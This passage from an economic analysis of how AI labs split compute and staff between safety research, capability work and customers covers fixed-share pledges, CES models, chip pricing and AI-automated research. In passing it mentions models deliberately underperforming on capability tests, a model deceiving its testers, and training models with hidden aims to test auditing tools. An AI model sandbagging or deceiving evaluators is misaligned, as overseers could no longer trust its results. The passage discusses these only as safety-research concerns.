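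If compute doubled once a year, a chip would keep 73 percent of its value after two years at σ = 1 and 49 percent at σ = 0.5. With the six-month doubling time, the safety team would have to quadruple its staff every year to keep the values of chips and researchers constant. Few research groups could grow that fast without the loss of productivity that Shah warned about at Google DeepMind.

### The best mix of chips and people

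By the dollar test, a team has the best mix when it is short of neither input, so the marginal products stand in the same ratio as the prices:

MP_C / MP_L = r / w.

Under the CES function, MP_C / MP_L is a/(1 − a) × (L/C)^(1/σ). Setting that equal to r/w and solving for compute per researcher gives

C/L = [a/(1 − a) × w/r]^σ.

So if pay doubles relative to the price of a chip-hour, the best amount of compute per researcher rises by a factor of 2^σ. Suppose the price of a chip-hour halves over the two years while pay stays the same, and the team started with the best mix. The next table compares the pledge with the best use of the same money.

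| σ | Best rise in compute per researcher | Output from a dollar of pay, compared with a dollar of compute, under the pledge | Staff growth with the best mix | Extra output from the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4-fold | 1.3 times | 3.3-fold | 2% |
| 1 | 2-fold | 3.6 times | 4.8-fold | 21% |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 25 times | 5.6-fold | 75% |

The pledge raised compute per researcher 7.1-fold, which is too much in every row. A pledge that covers only compute wastes little if compute and researchers are good substitutes, but it wastes a lot of money if they are complements, because the lab then has too few researchers to make good use of the chips.

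A pledge of compute therefore strengthens the case for hiring. At σ = 1, the lab could offer 3.6 times the going salary for one more researcher before another chip became the better buy. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) models research in general, with a σ of 1 and a stock of compute that grows faster than the number of scientists. It notes that if scientists were harder to replace, the best plan might put more money into them.

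The comparison assumes that the lab can find and absorb more researchers. If no good researchers are available at any salary the lab would pay, the surplus chips are no longer a missed chance to hire, though another team could still have used them.

### Why a share of spending is different

A promised share of compute is measured in chips and a promised share of spending in dollars, so the two promises diverge when chips get cheaper. In the example, the safety team's compute grows 16-fold while the price of compute halves, so the lab spends eight times as much on it. Pay rises 2.25-fold, so the ratio of compute spending to pay rises from 0.82 to 2.9.

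The best ratio follows from the formula for C/L:

compute spending / pay = [a/(1 − a)]^σ × (w/r)^(σ − 1).

At σ = 1 the price term disappears, so the best ratio stays at 0.82 however cheap chips become. At σ = 2 it rises to 1.6. At σ = 0.5 it falls to 0.58, so the team should buy more chips per researcher than before but spend a smaller share of its budget on them.

Whitfill and Wu used the same relationship in reverse, inferring σ from how labs' spending shifted as prices changed.

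A safety team with a share of spending could hire until another dollar spent on salaries did as much good as another dollar spent on chips, whatever the value of σ. A team with a share of compute could do this only if it also had a matching hiring budget. But a dollar pledge depends on the price the lab charges its own teams for chips, and the lab sets that price.

### Gan's model of a lab

Gan's three-way split of compute is part of a larger model that follows one lab from the point at which AI can do all of the lab's coding to the point at which AI outperforms top experts at virtually everything. In the full-speed scenario, this takes 18 months, safety's share stays at 5 percent, compute doubles every six months, and there is a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. A regulator chooses the shares that minimize this chance, subject to limits on the services customers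 lose and on how late each stage of development may arrive.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces the danger at every later moment. With a safety share of s, the pace of learning is

y(s) = ½ + ½√(s/5%).

The first ½ is the learning that needs no dedicated compute, so doubling a 5 percent share speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and quadrupling it by half. At a 5 percent share, every 8 months or so of learning halves the later hazard. Doubling the share shortens that time to 6.7 months, and quadrupling it to 5.4 months.

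Gan assumed the even split, the square root and the starting share, and took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent, which is his reading of another figure in that example. None of these values is a measurement, and the model does not include staff.

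The main version of the model also assumes that learning depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount. If a lab keeps safety's share at 5 percent for 18 months, safety's compute grows eightfold, but the pace of learning in the model doesn't change. The assumption would be reasonable if safety problems needed compute in proportion to the lab's total, or if the safety team had too few people to use the additional chips.

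Gan also tries a version in which a growing stock of chips helps safety research, because the part of learning that uses compute increases with the square root of the amount. With safety's share constant at 5 percent, the pace of learning nearly doubles over the 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 59 percent instead of 75. To get a similar reduction in the main version, the lab would have to roughly triple safety's share, to almost 15 percent, at customers' expense.

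### Committing before the facts are in

Labs have to make pledges before anyone knows how well safety research works. To see how much this uncertainty worsens the outcome, Gan has the regulator choose one constant split without knowing which of 13 sets of assumptions about safety research is correct. The sets differ on how productive the research is, whether knowledge gained from weaker models still protects against stronger ones, whether the amount of compute matters, whether danger continues after the 18 months of development, and whether safety work also advances capability.

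For each split, Gan calculates the regret, which is the additional chance of catastrophe compared with the best constant split for the true version. He then selects the split with the smallest worst-case regret. In the main case, that split gives capability research 50 percent of compute, safety 14.5 percent and customers 35.5 percent.

In the ten versions without capability spillover, the regret is never more than 0.28 percentage points, even when the regulator may take much more from customers. Safety's share doesn't affect how fast capability advances in these versions, so the regulator knows in advance which splits are feasible, and their ranking hardly changes from one version to another.

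The other three versions include spillover, so a unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research does. The worst-case regret in these versions ranges from 4.9 to 8.4 points, depending on the limits and on how much compute customers can use. Spillover brings better models to customers sooner, which offsets some of the services they lose when compute goes to safety. A regulator who had known about the spillover would have committed to a larger share.

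This result supports fixed shares, but less strongly than it seems to. When safety research is only a quarter as productive as in Gan's baseline, catastrophe is about 97 percent likely under the chosen split, and the best split is hardly any better. Regret is small there because nothing the regulator could choose would help much. All 13 versions also have the same diminishing returns to safety compute, but a shortage of researchers would change those returns. The result therefore doesn't cover the risk that a lab commits to more compute than its safety staff can use.

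Gan compares each constant split only with other constant splits. Keeping the share constant does more harm than choosing it early. With the same limit on lost services and no cut to capability research, the best constant share leaves a 57.7 percent chance of catastrophe. A share that starts at more than a third of the lab's compute and returns to 5 percent by the halfway point of capability development lowers that chance to 51 percent. A simpler plan, which cuts the share once from 25.8 percent to 5 percent, gets most of the benefit by lowering it to 52.1 percent. Safety compute used early protects against more of the danger, and customers lose less.

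But raising the share from 5 percent to more than a third multiplies the safety team's compute by about seven before the lab has time to hire. In the CES example, that would cut the value of another chip by as much as two years of growth did, to about a third of its starting value at σ = 1 and a twentieth at σ = 0.5. A lab following Gan's schedule would need to recruit the researchers first.

### What a fixed share protects

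The main argument for a fixed share is that it lets people plan. A safety lead who knows roughly how much compute will be available in two years can start a long project and hire for it. OpenAI's Superalignment team couldn't do this because its budget could change every quarter.

Short-term pressure in a lab mostly favors products over safety research. A product launch has a date and a revenue forecast, while delaying a safety experiment by three months rarely has obvious consequences. If managers decide each allocation on its merits that week, they can put off the experiment every time, even when everyone agrees that safety research deserves more in total. With a fixed share, managers don't have to decide each week how much safety research gets.

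A percentage also gives auditors a specific figure to check, if the lab makes the verified disclosures Lifland proposes. Most labs would have to change their accounting first. According to Gan, Anthropic's registration statement describes planning and assessing compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

### Hoarding, relabelling and blindness to need

A team with a guaranteed allocation has little reason to give any of it back. In the growth example at σ = 0.5, half the team's chips produce only 9 percent of its output, but returning them would still reduce that output and gain the team nothing. It would do better to run low-value jobs on them or keep them free in case someone needs them. A lab could also count the unused chips towards its pledge. Dean and Larsen propose a separate category for idle compute, which would prevent this.

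As the surplus grows, managers who see safety chips doing very little will be more tempted to relabel other work as safety, and monitoring is an obvious candidate. At the 20 percent overhead that Constantin reports for OpenAI, monitoring the workloads that use half of a lab's compute would take another 10 percent, which would satisfy a 10 percent pledge by itself. Monitoring might be a better use of the chips than another experiment nobody has time to interpret, but it isn't the research that the lab pledged to support.

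A fixed share also doesn't adjust to what safety research needs. If most of the work uses small models or a fixed set of experiments, its compute needs grow more slowly than the lab's total. In an emergency, such as when a new model is found to have been deceiving its testers, the team might need several times its usual allocation for a month, and managers could refuse because it already has its share. Anthropic expects its own measurements, which include the split of compute, to shift if labs agreed to slow down together, so a percentage chosen for today's conditions could then be badly wrong.

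If a lab's safety team is small and routinely loses arguments over chips, the protection of a fixed share is probably worth the waste. The objections to the pledge get stronger over time, because surplus chips accumulate as long as compute grows faster than staff.

### Other ways to promise compute

The table compares four rules over the same two years, in which the lab's compute grows 16-fold and its safety staff grows 2.25-fold. Under each rule, safety research starts with 5 percent of the lab's compute.

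| Rule | Safety's final share | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 0.5 | Value of one more chip, σ = 1 | Value of one more chip, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant compute per researcher | 0.7% | 2.3 times | 2.3 times | 100% | 100% |
| Compute per researcher doubles | 1.4% | 3.1 times | 2.9 times | 68% | 42% |
| Constant share | 5% | 5.4 times | 3.7 times | 34% | 5% |
| Share rises to 25% | 25% | 11.2 times | 4.0 times | 14% | 0.2% |

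A lab can set a compute budget per researcher, as Anthropic's fellowship does. Chips and people stay in proportion, so few chips go to waste. If σ is 0.5, doubling compute per researcher gives 79 percent of the output of a constant share, using 28 percent of the chips. A safety lead also has a good reason to hire, since each new researcher brings compute. But this protects safety compute only weakly. A lab can cut it by not hiring, and safety's share shrinks every year even if the lab keeps its commitment. A lab could also transfer people from other teams on paper to make the numbers look better.

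**A floor** is a low minimum share that the lab guarantees, leaving the safety team to argue for anything above it. With a floor of 2 percent instead of 5, the team would have 40 percent as many chips at the end of the two years and, at σ = 0.5, 87 percent as much output. A floor limits both waste and the damage from a bad quarter. However, managers may refuse requests for more, and the floor can easily become the most the team ever gets. The AI Futures Project's version includes the option of donating compute to outside nonprofits, which would be a good use of a surplus. An outside group with researchers but hardly any compute could gain a lot from a chip that adds almost nothing for a well-supplied team inside a lab.

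**A share that rises with capability.** ptd sets a 25 percent target, with larger shares to follow as AI becomes more capable. This target comes late. ptd cites a forecast that AI will surpass top experts at about 210 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, only five points past the target. The AI Futures Project would also adjust its minimums as the government measures capability. A lab could try to delay the increase by making its models underperform on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by fine-tuning the models on the tested tasks and by having AI systems review the lab's research for signs of it.

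In Gan's model, by contrast, a falling share does best. Which approach is better depends mainly on how much more productive safety research becomes as models improve. The AI Futures Project expects time late in development to be much more valuable, since more capable AI systems could help with alignment. Gan's model can represent that, but under his main assumptions, safety compute should rise relative to customers' compute only if safety research becomes more than 3.2 times as productive over the 18 months. Nobody has measured the improvement, but a factor above three seems plausible, since AI systems already do some safety research.

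Staffing is a more immediate problem for a lab that promises a rising share. In the last row of the table, the team has 36 times as much compute per researcher as it started with. At σ = 0.5, raising the share from 5 to 25 percent takes five times as many chips and adds 9 percent to output. The lab would need to hire much faster or find another source of research labour.

Labs can also commit to results or procedures without specifying how much compute or how many researchers they will use. Gan describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to have independent auditors assess their controls. The accord doesn't set an amount of compute for safety research. Leaving the amount open avoids waste, but it also lets the companies comply without funding any research beyond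 what their controls require.

A lab could fix much of what is wrong with a constant share by making it convertible. The lab would set the safety budget at the value of, say, 5 percent of its compute, and the head of safety could spend it on chips or salaries, or lend chips to another team in return for chips later. Managers still couldn't cut the total in a bad quarter, and the team would have a reason to give up chips it didn't need. In the growth example, choosing the best mix of chips and researchers for the same money raised output by 21 percent at σ = 1 and 75 percent at σ = 0.5. The gain would be smaller if experienced researchers were hard to find, and it would depend on a fair exchange rate. If the lab credited the safety team with only half of what its chips were worth to other teams, it would halve the value of any part of the pledge the team took as salaries.

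## Whether to value safety compute at market price or opportunity cost

A safety team that can trade chips for salaries needs to put a dollar value on a chip-hour, and a lab could defend at least four ways of doing so. The accounting cost is the lab's bill for its chips divided by the hours they run. The rental price is what the same hour would cost on the open market that day. The shadow price is what one more chip-hour would be worth to the lab, regardless of the market price. The opportunity cost is the value of the best use the lab gives up when it spends a particular hour on a particular chip on safety.

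If V is the most value the lab can get from a total amount of compute C, the shadow price is

λ = dV/dC.

If a lab allocates its compute optimally, the last hour adds the same value in every use, so the shadow price λ is also the value of the last hour spent on customers or on capability research. With one kind of chip and none idle, the shadow price therefore equals the opportunity cost. If the lab could freely rent chips in either direction, the rental price would equal both, because the lab would rent more chips whenever an hour was worth more than the rent and rent out its own whenever an hour was worth less.

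### When the prices differ

Labs buy most of their chips long before they use them. Gan reports that Anthropic's filing describes multi-year commitments made well in advance. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts these commitments at $542 billion or more, with terms of up to 20 years. Adding the SpaceX deals and data-centre leases that she lists separately gives about $800 billion, the total in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Labs owe the same amount whether a chip serves customers, trains a safety team's test model or sits idle. In the short run, a safety project's accounting cost is therefore a share of a fixed bill, and cancelling the project would save almost no money.

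Compute commitments can also outlast demand for the compute. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. If many did, the accounting cost would stay the same and the shadow price could fall below it. Safety research would then displace very little, but the lab would also be under the most pressure to cut spending.

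So far, labs' usual problem has been a shortage of chips. They often have to buy capacity before they know how much customers will want, and in the spring of 2026 Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). When a lab has to turn work away, another chip-hour is probably worth more to it than the contract price.

Idle hours have the opposite effect, since a chip that would otherwise do nothing has an opportunity cost close to zero. In the sample lab that Dean and Larsen describe, 7 percent of compute is idle. If a safety team could use half of that, it would nearly double the 4 percent that goes to research outside the capability category. But their idle category includes machines that are down and new racks not yet in use, which can't run experiments. It also includes hot spares, which are kept free to replace machines that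 fail, so a safety team could use them only for jobs it can stop at short notice.

Prices also vary with a chip's age. Nvidia's B200, which is newer than the H100, had an implied rental price of $9.52 an hour on 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. At the H100's transaction price and the B200's implied price, renting 10,000 H100s costs about as much as renting 2,900 B200s.

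A large training run usually needs thousands of matching chips with fast links between them, so a lab can't simply add its old ones. Giving the old chips to safety researchers, as OpenAI reportedly did with its Superalignment team, therefore takes little away from the main run. But those chips could still serve customers. Forlini describes software that Anthropic spent years building to match workloads to different kinds of chip. The better that software works, the more an old chip is worth elsewhere in the company.

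### One project at four prices

Suppose a safety team wants to train a set of models with hidden aims and test auditing tools on them. The work takes 100,000 B200-hours, or about 140 chips running for a month. Under a contract it signed earlier, the lab pays $5 per chip-hour (an invented figure, because labs don't publish their contract prices).

The shadow price is the hardest to estimate, but Anthropic's accounts give a starting point. The company reported $16.286 billion in revenue and $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Gan calculates from the filing that at most 27 percent of that spending, or $2.4 billion, went to serving paying customers. Each of those dollars therefore brought in at least $6.74 in revenue on average. If a chip-hour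 costs $5, that is about $33.70 in revenue per chip-hour.

The next hour of compute would bring in less revenue than the average hour, since a lab may have to lower its prices to sell more. In Gan's model, the last unit of customer compute is worth half the average. Applying that ratio gives a shadow price of about $16.90.

For the opportunity cost, assume that a quarter of the project runs on chips that would otherwise be idle and that the rest displaces customers.

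| Price | Per chip-hour | Whole project | Compute cost divided by pay of $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting cost | $5.00 | $500,000 | 0.50 |
| Rental price | $9.52 | $952,000 | 0.95 |
| Shadow price | $16.90 | $1.69 million | 1.69 |
| Opportunity cost | $12.60 | $1.26 million | 1.26 |

The last column affects the result of the dollar test. If the project also costs $1 million in pay, Greenblatt's exponents put the threshold at 0.82. The team is then short of compute at accounting cost and should ask for more chips, but it is short of people at any of the other three prices. With Rohin Shah's much lower threshold of 0.1, the team is short of people at every price.

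When a lab chooses between chips and staff, the right price for its chips is the value of what else they could have done, not their accounting cost, because the money is already committed. Over several years, though, a lab that expects its safety team to use more chips can order more, so the relevant price becomes the cost of new capacity.

If an hour of compute were worth $16.90 to a lab, it should be buying up the chips on the market at $9.52. Labs may not be able to get enough chips at that price in the large, connected blocks they need. Anthropic made a series of deals between May and October 2026 for up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX's compute, so it was buying more where it could. The $16.90 estimate may also be too high, because it leaves out the other costs of serving customers and treats all of Anthropic's compute as if it cost the same per hour of work.

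The estimate can also go out of date within months. Forlini's figures and the half-year totals imply that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from about $1.40 in the first quarter of 2026 to $2.10 in the second. It fell to about $1.70 in the third quarter, when revenue was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz) and compute cost nearly $10 billion (You).

Revenue and rents can move in opposite directions. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price of using large models fell 39 percent in a month while chip rents rose. If Anthropic's revenue per chip-hour fell by as much, half the average would be $10.30, barely above the rental price of a B200. Some of the drop in average price may reflect customers switching to smaller models, which use less compute for the same amount of text.

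### How labs divide their chips

No lab appears to publish an internal price for a chip-hour, but how a lab divides its chips is some evidence of that price. Gan collects estimates from Epoch AI that research and development took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. The estimate for Anthropic in 2025 is about 60 percent.

Anthropic's filing shows that at least 62 percent of its compute spending in 2025, and at least 73 percent in the first half of 2026, went to something other than paying customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, likewise estimates that less than a third of the half-year spending went to serving Claude's customers. The 73 percent is only a loose bound on research spending because it also covers free users and the company's internal use of its models.

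The filing describes one pool of compute with more demand than capacity, and calls the company "first and foremost a research lab". Anthropic apparently sells less compute than its customers would buy so that it can keep chips for research. If so, Gan concludes, it values an hour of compute used for research above the revenue the same hour would earn, and the $16.90 is a minimum for the shadow price.

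The inference is reasonable, but customers hitting usage limits don't prove it. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee who hits a limit wasn't going to pay more for the extra answers. Providing them would have kept the subscriber happy, which is worth less than a new sale. A lab may also misjudge demand a year ahead and then find it hard to move chips out of research halfway through a long run.

If managers can move chips between uses and choose to give safety 6 percent of research compute, they presumably think another hour of chip time is worth no more to the lab in safety research than in capability research. People outside the lab may value the two uses differently.

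### Taking chips from customers or from capability research

Gan measures the cost of safety compute in services that customers lose rather than in dollars. In his model, taking chips from customers immediately reduces the services they receive but does not change the date of any advance.

Taking chips from capability research delays each advance. Safety knowledge then has more time to build up before more dangerous models arrive, but people are also exposed for longer to the danger at each level of capability. Customers are worse off in this case too, because they wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research would have released once it finished.

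He compares the two at a point where capability research has 50 percent of compute, safety 14.8 percent and customers 35.2 percent. The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point of compute into safety. Hazard means cumulative hazard, H, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Services are measured in units of an index.

| | From customers | From research, if customers can use all the freed chips | From research, if they can use none |
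|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in hazard | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Services lost | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Cut in hazard per unit of services lost | 0.084 | 0.062 | 0.111 |

Each percentage point of compute taken from research delays completion by 0.11 months, or about three days, and reduces hazard by a quarter more than a point taken from customers. Whether research compute has the lower opportunity cost depends on how much customers lose from the delay. If they could use all the chips freed at completion, their share of the lab's compute would rise from 45 to 95 percent, so they would lose a lot by waiting. If they could use none of those chips, the delay would only postpone their access to better models.

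Extra safety compute costs the same whether it comes from capability research or from customers if customers would receive 63.5 percent of the lab's total compute once capability development is complete. Below that share, capability research is the cheaper source, and above it, customers are.

The 95 percent case depends on capability research ending when AI reaches the final level in the model. A real lab would probably keep trying to build better AI and use many of its chips for that. Customers would then get much less than 95 percent of the compute, which favours taking safety compute from research.

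Anthropic's accounts support the same conclusion for a different reason. Returns to research compute diminish, so losing a point of research share causes less delay when that share is already large. At a research share of 65 percent, losing a point causes a delay of 0.09 months, and the break-even rises to 97.4 percent, more than customers could receive. Gan puts the tipping point at a research share of about 64 percent. Anthropic's share was above that in the first half of 2026, at 73 percent, and just below it in 2025, at 62 percent. But if free users and other internal uses accounted for more than about nine of the 73 points, the true research share for 2026 could also be under 64 percent.

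The break-even also depends on the size of the programme. It is 63.5 percent when customers give up 11.5 percent of their services during the 18 months of development. It rises to 106.5 percent when they give up 34.5 percent, because customers then have so few chips left that losing each further one does them more harm. A large increase in safety compute should therefore come partly from capability research, even if every freed chip can serve customers.

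Gan's risk numbers are assumptions, including the split between risk from time spent at each level and risk from each new advance. The overall level of risk doesn't matter for this question, since the break-even is 63.5 percent whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 or 75 percent.

How much customers value extra services matters far more. Gan's main version values services at the square root of their quantity, an exponent of 0.5. Raising the exponent to 0.75 lowers the break-even to 42.9 percent, and customers should then pay even if they can't use the freed chips. Lowering it to 0.25 raises the break-even to 239.9 percent, so research should pay in every case.

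Evidence on prices favours a low exponent. Gan cites estimates that a 1 percent fall in the price of model use raises use by only slightly more than 1 percent in the short run, which puts the exponent near zero in his framework. The November figures are consistent with this. Price fell 39 percent and use rose 79 percent, which implies about 1.2 percent more use for each 1 percent off the price. One month is weak evidence, and new models may have increased use for other reasons. Still, the available numbers mostly favour taking extra safety compute from capability research.

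### Whether delay is a cost or a benefit

Slowing its own capability research is a cost to a lab. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a commitment to slow down only if the whole industry does, and as a warning that the company will lose to rivals unless AI does much of the work of improving itself. The lab's shadow price for a research hour reflects its fear of falling behind.

For everyone else, the sign is uncertain. Let v be the value of what an hour of capability research produces, and d the expected harm from bringing more dangerous AI closer by that hour. The opportunity cost of moving the hour to safety is then

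v − d.

Two people can agree on every fact about the chips and still disagree about whether the project costs society anything, because they estimate d differently. If v is $16.90, as in the worked project, someone who puts d at $5 should count the 100,000 chip-hours as a cost of $1.19 million, while someone who puts d at $30 should count them as a saving of $1.31 million, even before counting any safety results.

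In Gan's baseline, moving one percentage point of compute from research to customers, with nothing extra for safety, lowers the 57.7 percent chance of catastrophe by about 0.35 percentage points because it causes delay. The extra time for safety knowledge to accumulate reduces the hazard about five and a half times as much as the longer exposure increases it.

That depends on safety research being productive. When Gan keeps the danger fixed and lowers the productivity of safety research, the effect of delay changes sign at 16.3 percent of his baseline. At a tenth of the baseline, slowing capability research on its own makes catastrophe more likely, because the longer exposure outweighs the extra knowledge. Moving chips from capability research to safety still reduces the risk of catastrophe, because the safety research does some good, but taking the chips from customers reduces it more.

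The effect of moving compute from capability research to safety also depends on how the danger arises. If the danger comes entirely from new advances, a slower pace adds no exposure and gives researchers more time to prepare. If it builds up each month a powerful model is in use, and safety research produces nothing useful, the move raises the total danger by prolonging exposure. So people who expect safety research to succeed have a stronger case for delay than people who think it is hopeless, although the second group may be more frightened of AI.

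Delay also has drawbacks that Gan's model leaves out or treats crudely. The model covers one lab and uses a 12-month limit on delay to represent rivals who might overtake it. If a careful lab slows down and a careless one takes the lead, d could be negative for the careful lab's research even when it is positive for the industry's. Delay that applies to every lab avoids this problem, so the opportunity cost of an hour of capability research can differ depending on whether a lab acts alone or under an agreement.

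A lab isn't always free to ignore d. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. Anthropic's managers could therefore count expected harm when they decide what an hour of capability research is worth, though the duty doesn't specify what number to use.

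### What a lab can claim to spend on safety

A lab can make its safety spending look several times larger by changing the price it uses to value compute. The next table assumes that Anthropic's estimate of 6 percent for one week in July held for the whole first half of 2026, and that research and development took all of the 73 percent of compute spending that didn't serve paying customers. It applies the worked project's price ratios, including the invented contract price.

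| Price | Safety compute, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Accounting cost | $390 million |
| Rental price | $750 million |
| Shadow price | $1.3 billion |
| Opportunity cost, with a quarter of hours otherwise idle | $990 million |

The accounting figure is probably too high, because free users and internal work took some of the 73 percent. The other rows would shrink in proportion.

A percentage is harder to inflate because the price cancels out if it is the same for every chip-hour. The price no longer cancels out when safety researchers get different hardware from everyone else. For example, if safety has 5 percent of a lab's chip-hours, all on H100s, and the rest of the lab uses B200s, safety's share by rental value is only 1.5 percent.

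Labs sometimes cite the revenue they gave up for safety as well as the compute they used. In October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a critic by listing steps that he said were "very costly to us commercially" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). They include strict biological safeguards, a delayed release and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Revenue lost in these ways is an opportunity cost, and a valuation of safety compute at any price would miss most of it.

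The cost of delaying a model release could be large. Anthropic took in about $2.6 billion every two weeks in the third quarter of 2026. If holding back a better model for two weeks lost 5 percent of that, the loss would be $130 million, a third of the accounting cost of six months of safety compute. But the 5 percent is a guess, and customers who wait two weeks may spend the money later.

Claims like these are hard to check because they depend on what the lab would otherwise have done. Mowshowitz accepts that the steps were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. A lab gave up nothing for safety if it would have delayed a release anyway because the product wasn't ready or the chips to serve it hadn't arrived.

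An auditor can check contract and rental prices against documents, but has to rely on the lab's own account of its alternatives to assess a shadow price or an opportunity cost. In public claims, a lab should therefore report chip-hours by type of chip and value them at accounting cost. Opportunity cost is the better guide for managers inside the lab, who have to choose between a safety experiment and other uses of the chips. They should also record what the chips would otherwise have been doing, because the opportunity cost of an hour depends on whether the chip would have been idle, serving a customer or running a capability experiment.

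## When compute can do a researcher's work

Until recently, only people could decide which experiments to run and work out what the results meant. AI agents can now do part of that work. An agent that reads the literature, proposes a training method, writes the code and interprets the result supplies research labour, and it runs on inference compute.

Compute then enters the production function twice, because the same supply of chips runs both the AI agents that do research and the experiments. People are still needed for whatever the agents can't do. A safety lead who is short of researchers can use chips to make up some of the shortage, depending mainly on which parts of the research the agents can take over.

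### A model built from tasks

The simplest approach would be to count each AI system as some number of researchers and add it to the headcount. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that if researchers simply add up, enough first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He divides research into tasks instead and builds the model in these steps:

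1. AI can do a share α (alpha) of the tasks in AI research, and only people can do the rest. He calls α capability.
2. On the tasks AI can do, one unit of inference compute does the work of ν (nu) researchers. He calls ν efficiency. A lab with Z units of inference compute therefore has X = νZ researcher-equivalents of AI labour, alongside L people.
3. The tasks are complements. Here σ measures substitution between tasks, and his baseline is 0.61.
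4. The lab assigns people and compute to tasks so as to get the most research done. If AI labour is plentiful, everyone works on the human-only tasks, and research output is

R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

5. If α is larger than X/(L + X), there is too little AI labour to cover all the tasks it could do. People then help with those tasks, and output is just L + X.

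The formula in step 4 is a CES function whose weights shift from people to AI as α rises. However much AI labour the lab has, output can't exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)).

The table gives output at σ = 0.61, as a multiple of what the people would produce alone.

| AI labour per person | 26% of tasks automated | 50% automated | 90% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 researcher-equivalents | 2.0 | 4.3 | 11 |
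| 100 | 2.1 | 5.5 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 5.8 | 207 |
| Unlimited | 2.2 | 5.9 | 367 |

I took the 26 percent from Anthropic's estimate for August 2026.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision. This figure isn't quite the same as α, because Anthropic rates how far each kind of work is automated, while in the model AI can either do a task or not. But if α were 26 percent, even unlimited agents would only about double output.

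Automation also makes the remaining human researchers more valuable for a long time. With half the tasks automated and a hundred AI researchers per person, 1 percent more AI labour raises output by 0.05 percent, while 1 percent more people raises it by 0.95 percent. Adding one person then raises output about five times as much as it did before AI could do any of the work.

### Whether the process feeds itself

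Tadepalli built the model to find out whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and people. Research improves AI, which raises both α and ν, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Acceleration lasts only if two ratios are both above 1:

- efficiency returns = growth of ν / growth of research input
- capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / [(1 − σ) × growth of research input].

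If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only humans can do limit how fast the research can go, while improving capability alone means the lab spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

Nobody has a list of all research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the growth of α from METR's time horizon, which is the length, in human working time, of tasks that a model completes with 50 percent reliability. He assumes that AI automates short tasks before long ones. He calculates from the spread of human completion times on METR's 96 tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work.

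His central estimates of the two ratios are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Both ratios exceed 1 in 49 percent of his simulations, but he says this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The efficiency ratio is the lower of the two in 80 percent of the simulations, and learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

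The capability estimate may be too high. METR's horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, so by Tadepalli's rule the human-only share should fall by about two-thirds in five months. Anthropic's figures, which start at 1 percent in March, imply that it fell by a quarter. Putting that slower rate into his formula gives capability returns of about 1. The margin therefore looks smaller than 3.45 implies, though five months of one company's ratings can't settle the matter, especially since Anthropic counts only work that AI does largely on its own.

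A safety team doesn't need to keep this loop going, because it gets better agents whenever its lab does. The value of α for safety work matters more to the team, but nobody appears to have measured it separately.

### Agents and experiments on the same chips

Tadepalli leaves out experimental compute, though he calls it one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. A rough way to include it is to use his R as the labour in Greenblatt's formula, with the usual exponents of 0.55 and 0.45. A team with a fixed number of chips then has to divide them between running agents and running the agents' experiments. The next table assumes a hundred AI researchers per person in the middle two rows.

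| Tasks automated | Best share of chips for agents | Extra output from 1% more chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.45% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.48% |
| 90% | 45% | 0.81% |
| All | 55% | 1.00% |

At 50 percent automation, agents are so plentiful relative to people that adding more hardly helps, so nearly all the chips should go to experiments. At full automation, doubling the chips doubles output, because compute supplies both inputs. The surplus compute that builds up under a fixed-share pledge when hiring is slow would then be useful.

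If labour and experiments are stronger complements in safety research than Greenblatt's formula implies, extra agents will mostly wait for chips.

### Twenty million researchers

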